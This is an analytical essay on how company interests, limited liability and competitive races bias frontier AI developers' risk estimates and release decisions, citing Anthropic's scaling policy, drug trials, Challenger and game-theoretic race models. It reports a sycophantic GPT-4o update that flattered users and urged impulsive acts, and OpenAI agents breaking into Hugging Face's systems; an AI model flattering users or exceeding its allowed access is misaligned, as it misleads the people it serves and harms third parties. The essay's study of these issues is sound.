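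The pattern seems to have continued. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials that industry alone funded and 80% of the 106 that it partly funded.

But companies might get good results for an innocent reason, because they know their drugs well and pay for trials mainly when they expect the drug to succeed. In the six papers that examined the question, however, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies did. Choosing promising drugs would not cause that mismatch, but describing weak results too favourably would.

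It is also unclear how much of this bias is honest. Companies and their contractors design, analyse and write up most sponsored trials themselves, so Sismondo argues that the usual picture of company money swaying an independent researcher is often wrong. He also cites cases of outright misconduct. The review therefore can't separate motivated reasoning from deliberate choices. Like these companies, frontier AI developers run most of the tests on their own products.

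The review also found no significant difference in the harms that sponsored and independent trials reported. This favours AI developers, since AI risk estimates also concern harm. Interest may distort claims about benefits more than claims about safety. Alternatively, bias may be strongest where the sponsor most needs a particular answer. A drug that doesn't work is usually worthless, while doctors accept some side effects in one that does. For an AI company deciding on a release, the estimate of harm matters most. If the second explanation is right, bias in AI risk estimates is worse than the figures on drug harms suggest, but the review did not test this explanation.

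### The chance of losing a space shuttle

Unlike the lawsuits and drug trials, the space shuttle required NASA to estimate the risk of a rare disaster. After Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In his appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

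The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and NASA lost two of them, about one for every 68 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million. The engineers were about right. Experience does not usually settle disputes about catastrophic risk, and here the full record took 30 years and the loss of two crews to accumulate.

Feynman considered two explanations for the low figure. Managers might have wanted to assure the government of NASA's reliability to keep its funding, or they might have sincerely believed the figure, in which case they had communicated incredibly badly with their own engineers. He also described how NASA, under pressure from the launch schedule, altered its safety criteria to certify flights in time, often using apparently logical arguments.

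The shuttle case is strong evidence that an organisation's leaders can rely on an estimate of risk that is far too low while their own staff have a better one. It is weaker evidence that the leaders' interests caused the error. The managers had a greater interest in keeping to the schedule, but they also did different work and knew less about the engines, and nobody had assigned people to the two groups at random. The engineers' jobs also depended on the shuttle programme, yet they gave the higher estimate.

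The case fits selection better than a general bias among employees, because NASA had people with accurate estimates but did not base its launch decisions on them. NASA was also a public agency, so a schedule and a budget can create this kind of pressure without a profit motive.

### Pressure on Anthropic's decisions

Evidence from inside AI companies is scarcer. Some of the most direct comes from Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the development of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026. He described his reasons for that version the same month, in a personal capacity.

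Anthropic's previous policy, as people at the company generally understood it, required it to protect its models against theft by states once the models reached certain levels of ability in weapons or AI research. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. Declaring that a model had reached one of these levels could therefore have severely damaged the company, and he thought it would have had little visible benefit for the public.

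He wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He felt similar pressure to declare that the company's protections were on track. But he also wrote, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

Karnofsky advised on these matters, so this is good evidence that the pressure existed, but not that it changed any decision. His defence of the decisions is also compatible with bias. Suppose the evidence about each of a company's models is consistent with any risk between 1% and 5%. A company that chooses 1% every time never makes an unreasonable decision, but its estimates are still biased in its favour. Nobody could detect this by examining one decision at a time, and the people making the decisions are badly placed to detect it at all. The agents in the E-Settle experiments knew they were biased and still underestimated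 the bias.

Karnofsky has interests of his own. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had argued for about a year for the new policy, which removed the old commitment to pause. The pressure on the company's risk assessments was one of his arguments for the change, so he had a reason to emphasise it. On the other hand, employees rarely help their company by volunteering such information.

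His solution was to reduce the consequences of an unwelcome finding, which he considered excessive. He expects this to make it easier for staff to be honest in the new Risk Reports. He has a point, since people who lose less by giving a high estimate have less reason to avoid one. But a high estimate then also does less to stop a release. Any company that judges its own compliance faces this trade-off when it writes a strict rule, because more serious consequences could restrain the company more but also give its staff more reason to avoid the finding that triggers them.

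Karnofsky also describes a decision that went the other way, in which Anthropic resolved its doubt in favour of caution. In May 2025, the company activated stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that a model's risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The protections took a lot of work and sometimes blocked customers' harmless requests, but they did not require a pause. The contrast fits the idea that pressure on an estimate grows with how much the company would lose by accepting the answer, though one example cannot establish this.

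### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began to withdraw the update on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released the update. Automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold the update back because of these impressions alone. It released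 the update because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was relying on the automated tests and user trials over the testers' judgement.

OpenAI's decision to release the update despite its testers' doubts could be motivated reasoning, because it relied on evidence that people liked the product, which is what a company hopes to hear. But a panel with no stake in the release could easily have made the same mistake, since the doubts were vague, the numbers were good, and nobody was measuring the fault that mattered. OpenAI did not mention revenue or competition as a reason. One mistake also can't show whether a company tends to favour release. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often OpenAI had held back an update because its testers were uneasy, and how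 often it had released one with poor numbers because its testers were enthusiastic. But outsiders hear much less about the updates a company drops than about those it releases.

The case better illustrates whose evidence counts. Some staff had noticed that something was wrong and were able to say so, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than its measurements. It has since promised to block releases on the basis of such impressions, even when the measurements look good. When Anthropic assessed how well Mythos 5 could do AI research, it relied mostly on staff impressions, which were reassuring. The two companies faced different questions, so this difference doesn't prove that either was biased. But a company that gives impressions more weight when they favour release than when they count against it will underestimate risk. It could prevent this by deciding how much weight to give them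 before it hears them.

### Worried staff and impressive dangers

Many people at AI companies are unusually worried about AI, and some took their jobs because of that worry. Karnofsky writes that a large number of people at Anthropic are genuinely trying to reduce risk. Such people have reasons to overestimate danger. Their careers and reputations may depend on the problem being serious, and a researcher who finds an alarming behaviour gets more attention than one who finds nothing. Their presence makes AI companies different from most drug companies and could offset some or all of the pressure towards low estimates, but nobody has measured the net effect.

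People who fear AI in general do not always give a high risk estimate for the model their own company is about to release. The agents in the E-Settle experiments had no attachment to buyers or sellers before they arrived, yet half an afternoon in the role biased them. An employee who fears AI may also think that the world is safer if a careful company stays in the lead. She would then believe that a delay hurts safety as well as profit, so her fear gives her a reason to hope that the model passes.

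An employee building AI models may find motives other than money harder to correct for than greed. Moore and colleagues suggest that people who take a side for money can easily explain to themselves why they did it, and so have less need to change their beliefs. People who take a side for other reasons are more likely to come to believe in it. Self-selection also matters, because people who think nobody should be building these models are unlikely to apply for jobs building them.

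Another objection is that AI companies may profit by exaggerating how powerful, and therefore how dangerous, their models are. A model that can break into hardened computer systems sounds capable of almost anything, which may attract customers and investors. A company may also want to persuade governments that the technology is too dangerous for careless rivals to build. Both motives would tend to raise the company's risk estimates.

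This objection treats different claims as one. "Our model is extremely capable" and "future AI could be catastrophic" can both help a company, and so can "this product, with our safeguards, is safe enough to release". A company can make all three claims without contradicting itself, and all three may be true. Anthropic and OpenAI did much the same in 2026, when they described Mythos 5 and Astra as dangerous without safeguards and released them with restrictions. Whether to release a product depends on the last claim, which concerns the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A company can exaggerate its model's abilities and still underestimate that risk.

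If critics treat a low risk estimate as proof of commercial bias and a high one as proof of marketing, no estimate can count in a company's favour. They have to say beforehand which estimate would serve the company's interests. Usually it is a low estimate of the remaining risk from the product the company wants to sell now. The company has less reason to play down a model's capabilities when crossing a capability threshold means adding filters or restricting access, and it may even welcome the publicity. The incentive to play them down is strongest when crossing the threshold would mean a long pause.

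If interest biases these judgements, companies should be quicker to declare a threshold crossed when the response would be a small burden than when it would be a large one. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 fits that prediction. OpenAI's decision on Astra fits it less well, because the company took the cautious view even though it meant a delay. Nobody can yet test the prediction properly, because there are so few cases and companies publish little about the models they decided were below a threshold.

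## Why an accurate estimate can still favour release

A company could estimate every risk correctly and still profit from releasing a model that the public would be better off without. The company collects the income from the model, but if the model helps someone shut down a power grid or start an epidemic, most of the loss falls on people who never bought anything from the company. Economists call this kind of loss to others an externality.

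Courts can correct some externalities by making whoever causes harm pay for it. A company that expects to pay for all the damage has as much reason to prevent it as the victims do. However, nobody can pay more than they have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this limit affects behaviour. Someone is judgment-proof if they cannot pay for all the harm they cause. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident with a liability of $100,000 the same as one with a liability of $30,000, because they lose everything either way. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose only the first $100 million.

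In Shavell's model, people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take part in risky activities too often and take too little care when they do. Someone with very few assets takes no care at all, and care increases as assets grow. For an AI developer, taking part means releasing a model, and taking care means spending on safeguards.

### The company's limit and society's limit

Suppose a company must either release a model now or never release it, and the release would cause a disaster with probability p. The company gains G from the release and would lose W in a disaster, where W is everything it can lose, including its future profits. Its expected loss from a disaster is p × W, so on average it gains from release if p is below G/W.

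For society as a whole, including the company, the total gain is S and the total loss is L. Society gains if p is below S/L. Shavell uses the same rule, that someone should take part in a risky activity only if the benefit exceeds the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss.

In an invented example, G is $10 billion, W is $1 trillion, S is $20 billion and L is $5 trillion. The company's limit is then 1% and society's is 0.4%. The table shows the average result of releasing models with three different risks.

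| True risk of disaster | Company's average result | Society's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | gains $7 billion | gains $5 billion |
| 0.7% | gains $3 billion | loses $15 billion |
| 1.5% | loses $5 billion | loses $55 billion |

If the risk is between 0.4% and 1%, an honest company with a perfect estimate releases the model and society loses, because the company leaves out the $4 trillion of damage that it would never have to pay for.

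Bias makes this worse. If the true risk is 1.5%, an unbiased company holds the model back because releasing it would lose money. But if bias halves its estimate to 0.75%, the company releases the model at a true risk nearly four times society's limit. That release loses the company $5 billion on average, so its shareholders have a financial reason to want the bias corrected, but not to want the company to adopt society's limit.

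### What the example leaves out

In the example, the company can only release now or never, but companies can usually wait, learn more and improve their safeguards. Suppose the risk is 0.3%, which is below both limits, and a delay of a few months would reduce it to 0.1%. The delay would cost the company $3 billion and reduce its average loss by $2 billion, so it releases immediately. The delay would cost society $6 billion and reduce its average loss by $10 billion, so society would be better off if the company waited. The gap between the company's interests and society's can therefore lead the company to release too early, even when the risk is below both limits.

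The example also involves a single disaster, whereas much of the harm from AI may be gradual. A model might make thousands of small frauds slightly easier, or people might lose skills by relying on it too much. A company could afford to pay for harm like this but often won't have to, because victims may not know that the model played a part or may find it too expensive to sue. The harm is then an externality even though the company is not judgment-proof.

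Benefits to users and others could change the result in the company's favour. Users often get more value from a product than they pay for, and a model that speeds up medical research could benefit people who never use it. These benefits belong in S, which nobody can measure well. If S were $60 billion instead of $20 billion, society's limit would be 1.2%, and the company would be too cautious rather than too bold. But some of G may not belong in S. When a company wins a customer from a rival with an equally good product, it gains revenue but society gains little.

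Finally, the rules use averages, so they treat a loss of $5 trillion as 5,000 times as bad as a loss of $1 billion. Many people would give a catastrophe more weight than that, which would lower society's limit.

### The sums at stake for Anthropic

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public provides some real figures to set beside the invented ones. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must publish before such a sale, with the American securities regulator. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, the company offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The top price would value the company at up to about $1.4 trillion, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*.

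That is a rough figure for W, since it is what the owners could lose. The victims of a disaster could collect much less, because a large part of the company's value is future profit that the disaster might wipe out. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Insurance might not cover the rest. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

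A company worth $1.4 trillion has enough to lose that liability could deter it from risking many serious accidents. If a court held Anthropic fully liable for a cyberattack that did $300 billion of damage, the company would bear the full loss. The judgment-proof problem arises when a disaster costs more than the company can lose, as one on the scale of COVID-19 would.

G is harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. By the end of October, its annualized revenue was about $81 billion, or roughly $20 billion a quarter. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Delaying a new model could therefore be expensive, although many customers would presumably keep using the old ones.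 If a three-month delay cost half a quarter's revenue, and little of that loss were offset by lower costs, G would be about $10 billion. With W at $1.4 trillion, the company's limit would be about 0.7%. The assumption that half the revenue would be lost is a guess, and the true share could be much lower.

Much of Anthropic's spending would continue during a delay. By the November amendments, it had signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute, the chips and data centres that train and run its models. About $69.8 billion of this falls due in the 12 months from the end of September, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts, but it must pay at least $417 billion however its business does, according to Yeni Şafak. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that it expects to owe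 about $3.1 billion a month from December under one set of deals, with SpaceXAI. Its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

A delay could therefore reduce Anthropic's income without reducing its costs much. The company has little operating profit to absorb the lost income. It made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. CNN Chile attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute and $2 billion of non-cash charges for the company's donation programme.

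These bills do not force Anthropic to release a model early. Its cash and short-term investments are nearly twice what it owes in the next year under these contracts. Its chips would not have to sit idle during a delay either, because customers have wanted more computing power than the company can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic could probably afford to hold back a model for several months. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, particularly if rivals kept improving.

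Heavy commitments could also make a company less careful if its business went badly. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slow growth could strain its finances and increase the risk of default. Owners who expect to lose their company unless the next model sells have little left to lose in a disaster. This lowers W and so raises G/W. Anthropic was far from this position in November 2026, but a weaker developer could be in it.

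A successful release may also raise the price at which a company sells its shares. Anthropic was selling about 801 million of the 825 million shares on offer, so a price of $78 a share instead of $70 would bring it about $6.4 billion more. The buyers would pay that money, so it belongs in G but not in S. Anthropic announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two days before it planned to set the price. This timing doesn't show that the share sale influenced the release, and Anthropic said the models had passed rigorous safety tests.

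### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic warned investors that its safety decisions could cost them money and that its precautions could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't take them. The law also requires the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's founders, who will hold just over half the votes on most matters, may make decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*, which describes a draft of the filing.

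Anthropic also said that its regular judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release could be wrong, and that it cannot guarantee it will recognise every capability it should restrict. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company as saying that it may discover some abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said AI might advance beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models.

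These warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect, because companies about to sell shares routinely list everything that could go wrong. They may still help the company hold back a model later, since investors who bought shares after reading them will find it harder to complain. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, is more critical of them in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

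Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company described AI's risks to its shareholders but left out the risks its products pose to everyone else. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, wants Anthropic to publish a second document about risks to the public. His complaint is a little unfair, since a prospectus is meant to inform investors. Still, investors have a long account of what could reduce W, while the public has no comparable account of L.

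### Owners and staff would be victims too

A good objection to treating W as a sum of money is that the people who run AI companies would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else. No executive would think of human extinction as a $1.4 trillion loss, and the fear of dying may restrain them more than any lawsuit.

Owners share the danger with everyone else, but their interests differ because they receive much more of the gain. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. An owner expects to make $10 million from its release, while an ordinary user will get benefits worth $100. The owner gets 100,000 times as much for accepting the same chance of death. Even if they value their lives equally, it might be reasonable for the owner to take the risk and for the user to refuse it.

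Fear for one's own life restrains people only if they believe the risk is substantial, so it does not protect against a biased estimate. It also does little to prevent disasters that happen to other people. A cyberattack that killed thousands of hospital patients in another country would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it probably wouldn't kill anyone at the company responsible.

### Companies that care about outsiders

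The people who run a company may also care about strangers, in which case G and W don't fully describe their choice. In the invented example, outsiders gain $10 billion from the release and lose $4 trillion in a disaster. If the company counts these sums at half the weight of its own gains and losses, its limit falls from 1% to 0.5%, which is close to society's 0.4%. At a tenth of the weight, its limit is still almost 0.8%.

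So a company can close most of the gap between the profit-maximising limit and society's without being selfless, but slight concern for the public is not enough. Anthropic has a legal duty to balance the interests of stockholders and others, but the weight each should get is not specified. A company with good intentions could therefore adopt a limit near society's or one much closer to the profit-maximising limit, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it had chosen.

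### Lawsuits and reputation

Companies do pay for smaller failures. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit brought by authors. That was nearly 5% of the $32 billion that, according to Semafor, the company had raised from investors when a judge gave the settlement preliminary approval. The case was about copyright rather than safety, but it shows that a lawsuit can cost an AI developer a lot of money.

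Punishing small failures can also help to prevent large ones if the same precautions work against both. A company that fears being sued over ordinary crimes has a reason to build a filter that stops ordinary criminals, and the same filter may also stop a terrorist. Other precautions matter mainly in a rare disaster. Protecting a model against theft by a state, for example, is expensive and does much less to prevent the everyday failures that lead to lawsuits.

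A negligence rule can encourage care even when a company could not pay for the whole disaster. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose a precaution costs $4 billion and cuts the risk of the $5 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.7%, and the company's $1 trillion loss would all be damages. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the company $3 billion on average, so it isn't worth buying. Under the negligence rule, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway, so it saves $10 billion on average and has reason to buy the precaution.

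Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem affects care less under a negligence rule. But his model assumes that everyone knows what proper care is, and for frontier AI people still disagree about which safeguards are sufficient. The rule also does not discourage a careful company from releasing a model that remains too dangerous, because a company that has taken proper care pays for none of the harm. Shavell notes that this is true even of a company that could pay for all of it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines requirements to hold more assets or insurance, which could reduce the judgment-proof problem but might also keep smaller firms out.

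Reputational damage can penalise a company without a court case, but only if customers notice a failure and care enough to leave. They have less reason to leave if the harm fell on someone else. A company's failure may also damage its rivals' reputations. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. This shared risk gives developers a reason to watch one another, but the company responsible bears only part of the damage.

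OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that customers and investors can forgive a safety failure. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In mid-August, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annual revenue pace had passed $40 billion. In late September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Reuters, in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026), relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

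If these reports are roughly right, any loss of reputation from the break-in was too small to stop OpenAI from growing very quickly. An executive deciding whether to delay the next model would therefore have little reason to expect customers to punish a similar failure severely. The break-in may still have done commercial harm, since revenue might have grown even faster without it. OpenAI had cut its prices steeply in July and released Astra in September, either of which could have attracted customers, and some of the rise since March may have come before the break-in. The revenue figures are also unconfirmed and may not measure quite the same thing, and the valuation was what OpenAI hoped to get.

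## Competition and the most optimistic estimate

A company that gives full weight to the public's losses still can't control what its rivals do. If it holds back a dangerous model and a competitor releases a similar one, the public faces much of the danger anyway. When several companies are at the frontier, the least worried one decides when the public is first exposed to a new danger, and its release gives the others a reason to follow.

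### Five companies and one dangerous ability

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described the problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose any one of several people can take an action alone, and each honestly judges whether it is a good idea. The action happens if even one of them thinks it is, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

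Suppose five companies could each release a model with the same dangerous ability, and releasing it would be a mistake. Each company studies the question separately and has a 20% chance of wrongly judging the model safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one releases the model and exposes the public to the danger is about 67%.

The same thing happens with numerical estimates. Suppose the five companies' estimates are unbiased and their errors follow a normal distribution. The lowest estimate is then on average about 1.16 standard deviations too low. If one standard deviation means a factor of three in the estimated risk, the most optimistic company will typically put a true risk of 3.6% at about 1%. If commercial interest also lowers everyone's estimate, the two errors add up.

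These figures assume that the companies' mistakes are independent, which is too strong an assumption for AI. Developers use many of the same public tests, hire one another's staff and sometimes rely on the same outside evaluators, so they will often make similar mistakes. If all five companies always made the same mistake, the chance of a release would be 20%, the same as for one company. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the chance would be about 49%, and the lowest estimate would be about 0.82 standard deviations too low. Correlation doesn't make any company's estimate more accurate, though. If all five trust the same flawed test, they will all miss the same danger, and none will be able to warn the others.

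The curse also applies to some releases more than others. Companies judge their own models, with their own safeguards, so one company may release first because its filters are better rather than because it is more optimistic. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can also withdraw it. The curse is most serious when a release cannot be undone, such as when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to copy.

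Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position discuss the decision before anyone acts, defer to the group's judgement, or become more cautious on their own by remembering that their decision to act matters only if everyone else has decided not to. An AI company that is the only one ready to release should therefore ask what the others have noticed. This is hard in practice, because companies seldom announce that they have held a model back, and a rival that has released nothing may be behind.

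### A race between teams that know the risk

The unilateralist's curse depends on honest mistakes, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) showed that competition can be dangerous even if every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking.

In their model, several teams compete to be the first to build a transformative AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone. A team does best if it wins safely, less well if a rival wins safely, and worst in a disaster. "Enmity" is how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

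Suppose two teams know each other's ability, one is 0.3 ahead, and their enmity is 1, so losing is worth nothing to either. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win by choosing a level just under 0.5, and it would accept the resulting chance of disaster of slightly over 50%. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, because the second team would then have to give up safety altogether to catch up. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6, because the second team would no longer gain by taking a bigger risk to overtake it.

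The table gives the average chance of disaster at an enmity of 1, when teams' abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's ability, even their own | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous. A team benefits from its own safety only if it wins, and more rivals make winning less likely, so it has less reason to be safe. With more teams, the leader is also likely to have a closer competitor.

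Knowing who is ahead also raises the danger. A team that doesn't know may cut safety for nothing, because it might have won anyway or had no chance. When everyone knows, a team that is slightly behind can see exactly how much safety it must give up to win, and the leader has to respond. A team with a very large lead can be careful and still win, but such leads are uncommon.

Enmity matters even more in this example. If it fell from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster with two teams would drop from 50% to zero when nobody knows any team's ability, and from 67% to 42% when everyone knows every team's ability. Enmity can come from safety concerns as well as from greed or hostility. A company that thinks its rivals would handle powerful AI badly places a low value on their winning, so safety-minded companies that distrust one another can race as dangerously as greedy ones.

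The model simplifies a great deal. It has a single race with a single prize, while real companies release one product after another and share the market. Customers may also prefer a safer product, so safety doesn't always put a company behind. The teams in the model can't watch one another's precautions and agree to match them. Knowing that a rival is being careful could make it easier to slow down, although knowing that it is nearly as capable may speed up a race.

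### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety rules include a marginal-risk clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards or its pause if a competitor has already created similar risk. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what exists without it.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI examined these clauses in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (October 2025) and found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks compared their models with competitors' in some way. They think it is generally sensible to ask how much risk a model adds, but unusual to use a competitor as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

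OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no such clause. The company added one in April 2025. It applies when another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of ability, but only if:

- it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened;
- it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
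- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The conditions are demanding, and the last one should stop OpenAI from dropping all the way to a careless rival's level. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so a later version may treat rivals differently.

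Other companies were vaguer. In September 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it might adjust the security around a model if the model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. In February 2025, Meta defined its critical threshold so that a model crossed it only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means two equally dangerous models from different companies could both stay below the threshold, because either one could lead to the catastrophe without the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

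### Anthropic's commitment before and after February 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. The commitment covered training as well as release and did not depend on what other companies did. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

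Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. It could now lower its required safeguards if another developer had crossed or was about to cross one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. GovAI points out that this exception was in a footnote and made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

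On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the general commitment to pause. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), what the company promises depends on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
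| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that its own risk is contained | Delay as needed until its protection is at least as good as theirs |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

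A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

Anthropic has promised to delay when it is far ahead, or when all its close competitors are careful. It has made no such promise for a close race with a careless competitor, when the pressure to neglect safety would be greatest. Both promises also apply only to models that can dramatically speed up AI research, so they don't cover a model that is dangerous only in other ways, such as by helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below that level, so neither promise clearly applied to it.

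GovAI describes the new policy as changing Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic planned for strong protections and could lower them if competitors didn't keep up. Under the new one, it plans for weaker protections and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, and it promised to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors did.

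The new policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an undisclosed excuse. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publicly explain how their models and safeguards compare with its own and how much this affected the decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

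In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In the July version of the policy, Anthropic goes a little further and writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. This gives some indication of the company's intentions but does not oblige it to do anything.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that the public should care about the total risk from all developers rather than the risk from one. If a careful company stops while others continue without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense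 "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow AI development without regulators.

An invented example shows how a pause could backfire. Two companies each have half the users. The chance of a disaster in the next year would be 1% if everyone used the careful company's model and 3% if everyone used the careless company's. With the even split, it is 2%. Withdrawing the careful company's model raises the chance to 3% if all its users switch to the other model, and lowers it to 1.5% if none do. The pause lowers the risk only if fewer than a third of the careful company's users switch.

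Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, adds that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back. If he is right, a company that pauses to show good faith may only help a competitor that never wanted to slow down.

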